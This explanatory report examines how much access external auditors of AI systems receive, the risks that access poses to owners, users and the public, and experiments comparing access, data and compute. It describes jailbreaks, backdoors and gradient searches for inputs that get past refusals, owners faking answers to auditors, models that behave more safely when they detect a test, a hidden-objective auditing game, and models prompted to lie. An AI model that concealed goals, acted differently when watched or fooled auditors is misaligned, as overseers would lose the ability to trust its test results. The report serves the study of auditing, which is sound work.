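# External audits of AI systems: how much access auditors get, and what that access puts at risk for the owner

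## What is an external AI audit, and what might an auditor need to see?

An external AI audit is an examination of an AI system by a person or organisation outside its owner, the company or public body that controls the system. The auditor may be a specialist firm, a regulator, a university group, a charity or a newspaper. The system may be a chatbot, a hiring tool, a face-recognition product or the software that ranks posts in a social media feed. Most of what the auditor would like to examine is private, and the owner usually decides how much access to give. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved tug-of-war in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy.

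### Who counts as an external auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party gathers evidence about an organisation's activities, records and technology, and uses it to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets some standard. Under this definition, the auditor doesn't have to be an outsider. An internal audit serves the owner's board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a management function that reports directly to the board and should have unrestricted access to the company's information. A company can outsource this work, so an internal auditor may well work for another firm.

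Testing that the owner commissions and controls is harder to classify. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, criticized policy proposals for relying on audits "commissioned, executed, paid for and controlled" by the companies under scrutiny. One of their cases is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants and hired a consultancy, ORCAA, to audit it. The public received the results through HireVue rather than directly from ORCAA.

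Sources define "third-party audit" differently. Raji and colleagues use it for an audit by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose, such as the nonprofit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer, which would make the same nonprofit a second party. Who controls the work is a better test of whether an audit is external than whether there is a contract. An outside body that chooses its own questions and methods and can publish its findings is doing an external audit, even if the owner pays. One that tests what the owner asks and reports only to the owner is closer to a supplier. Many arrangements fall between these two.

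Sources also disagree about whether outsiders with no special access can audit a system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word "audit" for work with formal access, so a journalist who probes a public website would not be auditing it. A wider definition that includes the journalist is more helpful for discussing access, because a journalist with an ordinary account and an inspector in the owner's offices differ mainly in how much they can see. Independent audits are scarce even under a broad definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that address system-level risks, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents specified no auditor role.

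### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot runs on a model made up of weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. As the model processes a message, it computes intermediate values called activations. An auditor with access to both can investigate questions that test conversations can't settle. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Test conversations can reveal cases of pandering, but even a thousand conversations without any are weak evidence that the next will be free of it. Showing that the activations contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence, because the model would then have nothing to adapt its answer to. Access to the weights also allows fine-tuning, a short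 round of further training, which can bring back abilities that the owner had tried to train away.

A layer of software and settings surrounds the model. It includes the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the owner places before each conversation, and filters, which are separate programs that block certain messages on the way in or out. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same model can pose different risks after the owner relaxes a filter, adds a tool or routes some users to another model. An auditor who can inspect this layer can check that the version under test matches the one the public uses, and can tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. The two can look alike from outside, but if only the filter prevents a dangerous answer, anyone who gets round the filter gets the answer.

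Training data helps an auditor trace a fault to its source. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training sets, where earlier users had overlooked it. An auditor may also need the data to judge a copyright complaint or check whether a published test's questions were in the training set. If they were, a high score may reflect memorized answers more than skill.

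User logs record what people typed and what the system replied. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a 2023 post from a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data, ranks them above test queries as evidence, because an auditor writing test queries has to guess how people will use the model, while logs show how they used it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give the examples of a recommender system with a partisan lean and a chatbot that gives toxic responses. The ranking holds for harm that is already happening, but it is weaker for dangers that nobody has yet triggered, such as help with a weapon, where a clean log may only mean that no one has asked in the right way. Logs also don't show what happens after the user leaves. OpenMined notes that a streaming service has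 a record of which film it recommended at bedtime, but not of whether the viewer then slept badly. Where such evidence exists, other organisations hold it.

Finally, an auditor may need documents and access to staff. The list in Brundage and colleagues includes board minutes, incident reports, approval emails, records of computing use and interviews with employees. An auditor who has the owner's internal test results can skip what the owner has covered and focus on the gaps. Computing records may point to a training run that the owner never announced. Staff can tell the auditor whether the owner followed its written policy before a release.

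### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues took three terms for types of access from security and software testing and added a fourth. An auditor might, for example, want to know how firmly a chatbot refuses to explain how to forge a prescription.

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. The auditor words the request in 500 different ways and counts the answers.
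- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal values, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If the chatbot always prints the likeliest word, a refusal that won by 51% to 49% looks from outside just like one that won by 99% to 1%. The probabilities separate the two.
- With white-box access, the auditor can examine the weights and activations or run experiments on them. The auditor fine-tunes the model on a few dozen examples of compliance and checks whether the refusal survives.
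- With outside-the-box access, the auditor can see what surrounds the model: training data, documents, logs, internal test results and staff. The auditor reads the owner's test report and finds that the team tried the request only in English.

Black-, grey- and white-box access form a scale. Goyal and colleagues move along it in steps, from the model's output to its probabilities and then inward through its layers, one at a time. Outside-the-box access is separate from this scale, so an auditor may have every document and no weights, or the reverse. White-box work does not always require a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the weights but cannot take them away.

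Researchers draw the lines between access levels differently. Many chatbots write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes seeing that text as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list it under grey-box. A reader of an audit therefore needs to know exactly what the auditor could see. The reader also needs to know how long the auditor had access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

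According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other, while outside researchers, civil society groups and users have black-box access. The survey in Brundage and colleagues, which describes the position in December 2025, found less access for third parties, with most evaluators of the leading companies' models having the same access as the public.

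### Why outsiders need access

According to OpenMined, external access has two purposes, "validation and coverage". Validation means checking the owner's claims, and coverage means asking questions the owner did not ask or did not answer in public.

Raji and colleagues recount that the face-recognition company Clearview AI claimed its system was 100% accurate across all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. An outsider with access to the system and the test images could check that figure. Even if the figure were correct, it would not settle whether Clearview had any right to collect the faces, which became the subject of several legal actions.

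Official testers can overlook questions too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades, an audit by the advocacy group Algorithmic Justice League, drew attention to such differences. Later measurements showed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

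External auditors sometimes contribute by judging a system against a different standard. US courts used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite verdicts when nobody has settled which criteria the system must meet.

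The two purposes require different kinds of access. An owner who has made a specific claim can assemble the evidence for it in advance. Coverage calls for broader or more flexible access because it includes questions that no one has yet asked, and nobody can prepare the evidence for those ahead of time. Owners find this broader access the hardest to give.

### Too little checking, too much access

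According to the 2023 post by OpenMined, outsiders never check many important properties of powerful AI systems, and the few outsiders whom owners do admit often receive too much access. This needlessly puts security, users' privacy and the owner's intellectual property at risk.

Later work supports the first half, but the second seems to conflict with the finding that most evaluators get no more than public access. Both can be true because the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Only being able to send a model messages is too little access for an auditor who wants to know what it has learned, while a full user log is too much for one who needs a single percentage. The same auditor can have both problems at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still described it as unclear how to balance meaningful access against misuse, theft or disclosure.

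An owner can give an auditor access in four main ways. In an open release, the owner publishes a model, dataset or code so that anyone can copy it. With API access, the auditor queries a system that stays on the owner's machines, using an interface that accepts a fixed set of requests from outside software. With on-site access, the auditor works on the owner's premises or machines and takes results away only with permission. With trust-based access, the owner relies on vetting, contracts and reputation to protect the material, and no technical barrier stops the auditor from misusing it.

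### An example: one question about a chatbot

Take an invented company that runs a chatbot and holds a log of 10 million conversations. An external auditor asks whether harmful replies are more common for users under 18 than for adults. The answer is a comparison of two rates:

gap = (harmful conversations with under-18s ÷ all conversations with under-18s) − (harmful conversations with adults ÷ all conversations with adults)

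Suppose under-18s had 1 million of the conversations, with harmful replies in 2,000 of them, and adults had 9 million, with harmful replies in 9,000. The rate is 0.2% for under-18s and 0.1% for adults, so harmful replies are twice as common in under-18s' conversations.

To find out whether teenagers receive harmful replies more often than adults, the auditor needs the chatbot's logs. Test messages could show that the chatbot is capable of a harmful reply, but not how often real teenagers receive one. A sample of 1,000 conversations from each group would be too small, because the auditor would expect only about two harmful ones from the teenagers and one from the adults. Reading the whole log at one conversation a minute, day and night, would take a person 19 years. The auditor therefore needs a program that labels replies as harmful, and must read enough conversations to know whether the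 program makes more mistakes with teenagers' slang than with adults' prose.

The auditor also needs users' ages, which the log may not contain. The company may have only the birth dates that users entered at sign-up, and a 14-year-old has an obvious reason to lie about theirs. A school or a phone company might have better information, but it would then have to take part in the audit.

But the weights may be of no use here, because they hold no record of who asked what or how old that person was. They could matter if the auditor then asks what causes the gap. If teenagers raise riskier subjects, the gap will appear even if the chatbot treats both groups alike. The auditor could test this with only black-box access, by sending the same messages with different stated ages. If the replies differed, the auditor might examine the system prompt, the filters or the weights.

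The answer to the original question is two percentages. The simplest way to get them is to give the auditor the full log, with an age beside each conversation. That log includes whatever millions of people have told the chatbot about their health, families and jobs.

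## What does an owner risk by giving an auditor access?

If the company in that example handed over its full log and the log leaked, the company might pay fines and lose customers. Strangers, employers or relatives could read what its users had typed in private. The company alone decides whether to share the log, but its users would bear part of the harm. A stolen model could harm even more people, including some who had never used the chatbot.

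### Who bears the loss

An owner risks exposing trade secrets, such as how it gathers training data, how it trains its models and what it plans to release next. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of staff, might carry such secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies could pass on know-how without meaning to.

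Theft of the weights would usually be worse for the owner, because the thief would get the trained model without paying for the training.

An audit can also hurt an owner even when nothing leaks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses reviews in which an outsider checks whether an AI company follows its own safety policy. A review showing that the company knew about a potential harm and did nothing may help someone prove negligence in court. Bad findings can damage the owner's reputation even if they are wrong. The review also takes up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers, which small companies may be unable to spare. Sharing material with an auditor can also break the law. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may bar foreign nationals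 from seeing certain information.

In a leak, users mainly risk losing their privacy. So do the people they have written about, such as a patient, a colleague or an ex-husband, who may never have used the chatbot. Users can't change a leaked medical history as they could a password. The leak harms the owner only if someone discovers it and traces it back.

The main risk to the public is misuse. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own machines without the owner's filters, and the owner can't cut off their access. An evaluator could also misuse a model without stealing it. Evaluators sometimes test a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. They add that transcripts of an owner's internal tests may contain hazardous details, for instance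 about specific pathogens.

### Which parts of a system carry which loss

Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of two dozen sources of information that a reviewer might use, from public to high. The table lists nine of their ratings, along with the main losses that could follow from access and who would bear them.

| What the auditor sees | Confidentiality (Homewood and colleagues) | Main possible loss | Who bears it |
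|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies through an API | Public | Little beyond what customers already see | Owner |
| Organisation charts | Low | Names and roles of staff | Owner, staff |
| Internal reports, including incidents | Low | Liability, reputation | Owner |
| Board minutes | Medium | Business plans, liability | Owner |
| Staff messages about operations | High | Security weaknesses, embarrassment | Owner, staff |
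| Results of internal tests | High | Hazardous details, ways round safeguards | Owner, public |
| System logs | High | Private conversations, if the logs include them | Users, owner |
| Model design and training process | High | Trade secrets | Owner |
| Model weights | High | Theft of the product, misuse | Owner, public |

The ratings are a guide to how closely a company would guard each source, but the other losses do not always follow the same order. Reports on past incidents have a low rating, yet they may be the company's most useful documents to someone suing it. The list has no separate entries for training data or users' conversations, where most of the privacy loss lies. It includes the weights only through arrangements designed to keep them private, and the rating is still high.

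Gomez and colleagues use the same four groups of sources as Homewood and colleagues but rate each group as a whole. They rate structural information, which describes how a company intends to govern itself, as low security risk. The risk rises for procedural, then operational, then technical information, which includes weights and logs. Board minutes fall in the lowest-risk group, although Homewood and colleagues rate them as medium risk. The medium rating seems safer for a company whose minutes discuss an unannounced model or a takeover.

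The risk also depends on how much detail the owner provides. Under the scheme that Charnock and colleagues propose, an owner could give an evaluator a list of the topics it excluded from its training data, which would reveal little, or a full breakdown of the data and how staff selected and filtered it, which a competitor could imitate. Similarly, a list of safety filters would be of little use to an attacker, but the filters themselves, with the scores at which they block a message, would let the attacker practice getting past them.

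### Why sharing information differs from lending an object

An auditor who is given a file could return one copy and keep another, and the owner would not see anything missing because the owner still has the original. A carmaker that lends a prototype to a testing laboratory doesn't have this problem, because it can ask for the car back, nobody else can drive the car while the laboratory has it, and the mileage shows how far it was driven.

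Once someone has received a piece of information, usually no technical limit stops them from misusing it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copy problem. The person may face legal penalties or damage to their reputation, but only if somebody finds out. An owner who sees a competitor adopt a training method like its own might suspect the auditor, but the competitor could have invented the method independently or hired one of the owner's engineers.

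Trask and colleagues write that the copy problem "can never truly be solved", although technical tools combined with legal and social measures can reduce the harm. They add that it arguably should not be solved. One reason to agree is that if an owner could control every later use of what it had shared with an auditor, it could withdraw the evidence behind a finding it disliked.

### Why one fact often brings others with it

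An owner might try to limit the damage by sharing only what the question requires, but this is difficult because of what Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem. Their example is a driver's licence shown at the door of a bar. The doorman needs to know only that the customer is old enough, but the licence also shows a name, an address and an exact date of birth. If the customer cut out the date and handed over only that piece, the doorman would have no reason to believe it.

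An owner may have to share more information than an auditor needs, for two reasons. Sometimes the format makes the relevant part hard to separate from the rest. Surveillance video that places a suspect on a street, for example, also shows everyone else who was there. In other cases the relevant part is easy to separate but is not credible without the rest.

The chatbot audit runs into both problems. The company could simply send the two percentages the auditor wants, but, as with the scrap cut from the licence, the auditor couldn't check that they were genuine. To trust them, the auditor must know that the company counted all the conversations and labelled the harmful ones properly, which means reading some of them. Removing names would help only a little, because anyone who knows a user's village could recognize her if she mentions it along with her rare illness and her employer. Trask and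 colleagues note that people can sometimes reverse anonymization when they have enough other information. They also describe data whose private and useful parts are hard to separate, such as a brain scan from which a hospital wants to remove anything personal without spoiling it for cancer research.

The owner and the auditor could ask a trusted third party to read everything and report only the answer. But the third party would then hold all the sensitive material, and someone would have to oversee them. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Ordinary auditing has it too, because checking secret information by conventional means usually reveals it to the checker. For example, a tax inspector looking for fraud has to go through a company's payments in detail.

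### Why the two sides struggle to agree terms in advance

The owner and the auditor must first agree on what the auditor will see. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a similar difficulty in selling information. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, but by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". The seller therefore has good reason not to reveal it before the sale, even though the buyer has good reason not to pay for something he can't inspect. After a sale, the buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and end the seller's monopoly.

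Auditors, many of whom are paid by the owner, have the same trouble as buyers of secrets in judging material they have not seen. Suppose an owner refuses to release a document about how it filters training data, saying that the document is commercially valuable and has no bearing on safety. The auditor would have to read the document to check either claim, and the owner can't defend the refusal in detail without describing what it wants to hide.

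Arrow suggested that a buyer in this position may go by the average value of similar information in the past. Similarly, an auditor may ask for whole categories of documents because some of them have been useful before. The owner, knowing that some documents in a category are valuable, may refuse the whole category. Both responses are reasonable, but they lead the auditor to request too much and the owner to offer too little.

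Arrow thought that legal rights, such as those from a contract or a patent, could provide "only a partial barrier" to the spread of information. It is hard to define an item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Employees take knowledge with them when they change firms, and any productive use of information reveals some of it. A published audit report is one such use. If it explains why a safety filter failed, it has to reveal something about how the filter works.

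### When the owner's choice is wrong for everyone else

Arrow names the gap between private and social benefit as one of the classic reasons why a competitive market can misallocate resources. A simple model shows how that gap could affect audits. Imagine that an owner can increase access in small steps, starting with test messages and moving towards the weights, the logs and the internal documents. Each further step adds a little less to what the audit is worth and a little more to the expected loss, meaning the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. An owner who considers only its own interests will stop at the point where

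owner's marginal benefit = owner's marginal expected loss

"Marginal" means the amount added by one more step. The owner's benefits include advice on fixing faults, easier sales to cautious customers and perhaps cheaper insurance. Other people benefit as well, because they learn whether the system is safe to use, and they face the losses to users and the public described above. Access would be at the best level for everyone together where

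owner's marginal benefit + others' marginal benefit = owner's marginal expected loss + others' marginal expected loss

At the owner's stopping point, the owner's benefit and loss are equal and cancel out. The value to society of one more step is therefore

others' marginal benefit − others' marginal expected loss

An owner gives an auditor too little access by withholding material when sharing it would do more good than harm, and too much by sharing material when that would do more harm than good. An owner can make both mistakes in the same audit, by withholding weights when testing them would benefit outsiders and handing over conversations whose exposure would mostly hurt users.

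OpenMined's website says the present arrangements work against the interests of auditors, developers and the public. The model supports this only in part. Refusing access may be the owner's best available choice even when that is bad for everyone else, so an owner may see no reason to change. All sides could gain from a new access route that gave auditors the same answer with a smaller chance of loss for the owner.

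When a trade secret such as a training method leaks, the competitor's gain offsets some of the owner's loss, so society loses less than the owner does, at least until companies respond by spending less on research. Arrow argued that distributing existing information freely is efficient if passing it on costs nothing, but that this would leave no reward for producing it. If criminals can use a stolen model, society loses more than the owner does, possibly much more.

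### An example with invented figures

Suppose an auditor also asks the chatbot company for permission to run tests on the weights and for a copy of the full user log. All numbers in this example are invented.

The weights are worth $500 million to the company, and the tests create a 0.1% chance of losing them, so the expected loss is $500,000. The company values the test results at $300,000, so it refuses the tests. Users and the public would gain $2 million from the results. Thieves could use the weights to do $1 billion of damage to other people, an expected loss of $1 million at the same 0.1% chance.

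The log also has a 0.1% chance of leaking. A leak would cost the company $50 million, so its expected loss is $50,000. The company again values the results at $300,000, so it agrees. But the log covers 5 million people, who would lose an average of $400 each in a leak, or $2 billion in total, so their expected loss is $2 million. Others would gain $1 million from the results.

| Step | Owner's gain | Owner's expected loss | Others' gain | Others' expected loss | Owner's decision | Net value to everyone |
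|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the weights | $300,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $1 million | Refuse | +$800,000 |
| Copy of the user log | $300,000 | $50,000 | $1 million | $2 million | Agree | −$750,000 |

The company makes the wrong choice for society both times, although it has done its own sums correctly.

The decision about the weights depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. The company would agree if the chance of loss were below $300,000 ÷ $500 million, or 0.06%, but it cannot tell from past incidents whether the true figure is 0.1% or 0.05%. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. That count shows the danger is real, but an owner cannot turn it into a chance per audit without knowing how many third parties had access and how many of them were reviewers.

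A small risk per audit adds up over many audits. If 100 audits each carried an independent 0.1% chance of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A company that would go bankrupt after a $500 million loss may also refuse a risk even if the expected loss looks acceptable. But the owner should count only the risk that the auditor adds. If several hundred employees can already reach the weights, giving access to one closely watched auditor may add very little.

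### How strong is the owners' case?

Society has little reason to prevent some of the losses an owner risks from an audit. If an audit leads to a successful lawsuit, the owner compensates people it had already harmed. If an accurate report drives customers away, they have learned something they wanted to know. There is more reason to prevent losses from mistaken reports. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer may wrongly find a company in breach of its own policy and bring it undeserved bad publicity. This risk is a reason to use competent auditors and give them enough information, since restricting access makes such mistakes more likely.

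Trade secrets are a better reason for caution, but companies can also use them to hide faults. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a safety filter's settings would help an attacker or a competitor, but they would also show an auditor whether the filter was too weak. A company might therefore refuse to share them either for good security reasons or because the filter is bad. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors do in other fields, and that an arbitrator should settle disputes. The arbitrator would probably have to see the secret, which brings back the recursive oversight problem on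 a smaller scale.

A reviewer who learns how a company protects its systems could leak that knowledge, but might also find a weakness the company had missed. Homewood and colleagues conclude that the security benefits of compliance reviews may outweigh the risks, and note that banks and cloud providers routinely submit to private security reviews. Companies also pay penetration testers to break into their networks and write down how they did it, even though the report would be useful to a criminal.

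Other industries accept deep access too. Financial auditors read confidential accounts and contracts. In 2017, according to Homewood and colleagues, every S&P 500 company used one of four accounting firms, so competitors must often have shared an auditor. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion for AI companies would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That may be reasonable for individuals, but the history of accounting gives little support for barring rivals from using the same firm. Companies considering a merger sometimes go further and let outsiders examine their secrets on behalf of a competitor. Brundage and colleagues describe these outsiders as "clean teams", who may see the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

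In aerospace, outside auditors check how an aircraft's parts and software work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* dates these audits to the 1960s and reports that they are now mandatory for all aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when there is less outside checking. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts by the time of its two crashes, which killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. But access alone doesn't guarantee a good audit. Enron's auditor had access to the company's books and still failed to prevent a well-known accounting scandal. Enron was paying the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a reason to keep Enron happy.

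These comparisons undermine the claim that trade secrets and close outside inspection are incompatible, but they are weaker evidence that AI companies could copy the same arrangements unchanged. Someone who steals a model's weights has much of the product already, while a rival who steals a company's accounts still has to build one. An AI auditor may also need to read millions of intimate conversations, which few financial auditors have to do. Where the law requires an audit, as it does for aircraft, every competitor has to accept similar exposure, but an AI company that volunteers for a deeper audit than its rivals takes on the extra risk alone.

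## How much does deeper access improve an audit?

Deeper access increases the owner's risk, so it matters how much more the auditor would find. Companies and researchers have disagreed about this. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who call that claim unsubstantiated, argued in 2024 that auditors who see only inputs and outputs will miss serious faults. An experiment published in November 2026 suggests that how much deeper access helps depends on what the auditor wants to know.

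### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue mainly that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the messages a system might receive, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Such guesses have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (messages worded to get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers, such as a particular phrase, that change a model's behaviour).

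Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 conversations at random from a chatbot's normal use and finds no harmful replies. If the true rate of harmful replies were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but in a log of 10 million conversations, that could still mean almost 30,000 harmful replies. The auditor would also miss a backdoor triggered by a phrase that ordinary users never type.

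White-box access lets the auditor search faster for inputs that get past a model's refusals. The auditor can use the weights to calculate gradients, which estimate how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words refuses a 20-word request, there are about a million ways to change one word of that request. With black-box access, the auditor has to send each variant to learn whether it works, and a flat refusal gives little hint of whether the last change helped. One gradient calculation gives a rough estimate for all million variants, and the auditor can then test the few hundred most promising. This makes a gradient-based attack a harder test for the model than guessing alone.

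Black-box results can also mislead. An owner who knows the auditor's tests can adjust the system's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased. They are equally doubtful about explanations that an auditor builds from outside the system. For example, an auditor might change one detail of a loan application, see the decision flip and conclude that this detail was the reason.

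A newer argument for deeper access concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently, perhaps more safely, during the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this could undermine the evidence from test conversations, and that evaluators therefore need white-box access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo raised this concern about the low rates of deception in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo evaluates models for a living and would benefit from deeper access, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that interest. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

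These arguments show which techniques each level of access allows, but not how many more faults an auditor would find by using them. Much of the practical evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, external evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025 with an auditing game, in which researchers deliberately give a model a hidden objective and challenge auditors to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, auditors with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team with only API access did not. The result favours deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the weights, the training data or the combination made the difference. A single game with a few teams also can't separate the effect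 of access from the auditors' skill.

### An experiment with three resources

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps an auditor compared with other resources. They replaced human auditors with probes, small neural networks trained to carry out an audit. They trained each probe on cases with known answers and tested it on new ones.

They varied three resources:

- Access ran from the model's output, through the numerical scores behind it, to the hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation inside the model, starting with the one nearest the output.
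- Data was the number of queries, or of recorded conversations, that the auditor could use.
- Compute was the size of the probe, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

The researchers tested every combination of these resources 64 times, with different random choices each time. They drew contour lines joining combinations that gave equally good audits. If an auditor with many queries and no access to the model's internals does as well as one with few queries and deep access, an owner who wants to protect its model could offer more queries instead of deeper access.

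They applied the method to three tasks. Two used classifiers, simple models that sort cases into "yes" and "no".

| Task | Systems audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect faked answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

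### Fairness gaps: more queries help most

The fairness gap in this experiment is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring tool accepts 50% of men and 45% of women, its gap is 0.05. Goyal and colleagues measured how far, on average, the probes' estimates were from the true gap.

Access to internals cut this error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With 100 queries and a large probe, the classifier's yes-or-no predictions alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

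Ordinary sampling arithmetic explains why. An auditor who compares two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, using n people from each group, can expect a typical error of about

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The largest sample in the experiment was 100 queries, or 50 per group. If both rates are near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.10. That is twice the hiring tool's gap of 0.05, so the auditor could easily miss the gap or find one in the wrong direction. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 100 times as many queries, or 5,000 per group, and the gap is then easy to detect.

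Seeing the hidden layers for the same 100 people does not make the sample larger. The probes could improve somewhat on this simple calculation because they had learned from more than a thousand other classifiers how outputs and gaps tend to be related. But the outputs already contained the information that defined the gap.

Rare outcomes require even larger samples. In the earlier chatbot example, with rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, 1,000 conversations from each group give a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.1-point gap. With 100,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.017 points, and the auditor could be confident that the gap is real.

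An auditor who held the weights could run the model as often as they liked. For this purpose, though, the weights would only provide more queries, and the owner could allow those by raising its API limits instead of handing over the model. The auditor might still want access to the model's internals to find out why the gap exists. For example, a hiring tool might be using postcode as a substitute for race, and the size of the gap alone would not reveal that.

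### Faked answers: predictions alone are not enough

An owner who knows which requests come from an auditor might send back false answers. Goyal and colleagues tested one way to do this, in which the owner reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. For example, when an auditor asks about a loan applicant whom the model rejects, the lender might return the response for a similar applicant whom the model accepts. The probe had to distinguish these substitutions from honest responses.

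The researchers scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

When the auditor saw only the model's predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A "yes" for one applicant looks the same as a "yes" for another, so the auditor could recognize a wrong answer only by already knowing how the model treats that applicant.

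Seeing the raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the applicant that later layers have lost. Together, these gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable, although that average includes probes trained on only one query per model. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

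How much access the auditor needed also depended on how carefully the owner cheated. In the main test, the researchers chose a substitute that was similar to the original input but for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They also tried a cruder method, choosing the most similar input with the opposite prediction. Those substitutes tended to lie close to the model's dividing line between "yes" and "no", so their raw scores were suspiciously close to zero. An auditor who could see the raw score could then detect the substitution almost perfectly.

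All the fakes in this test came with real internal values, which the model had computed for the wrong input. An owner might instead invent the internal values, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder than inventing an answer because the values have to fit together across many layers, but they did not test this. An owner could also run a different, better-behaved model for the auditor. Its internals would match its answers, so this method would find nothing wrong.

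### Lies: one hidden layer helps, but mostly with familiar lies

The lie-detection task used four language models that anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of parameters). The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive the user. When told to deceive, Llama said Bishkek was not a city but a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

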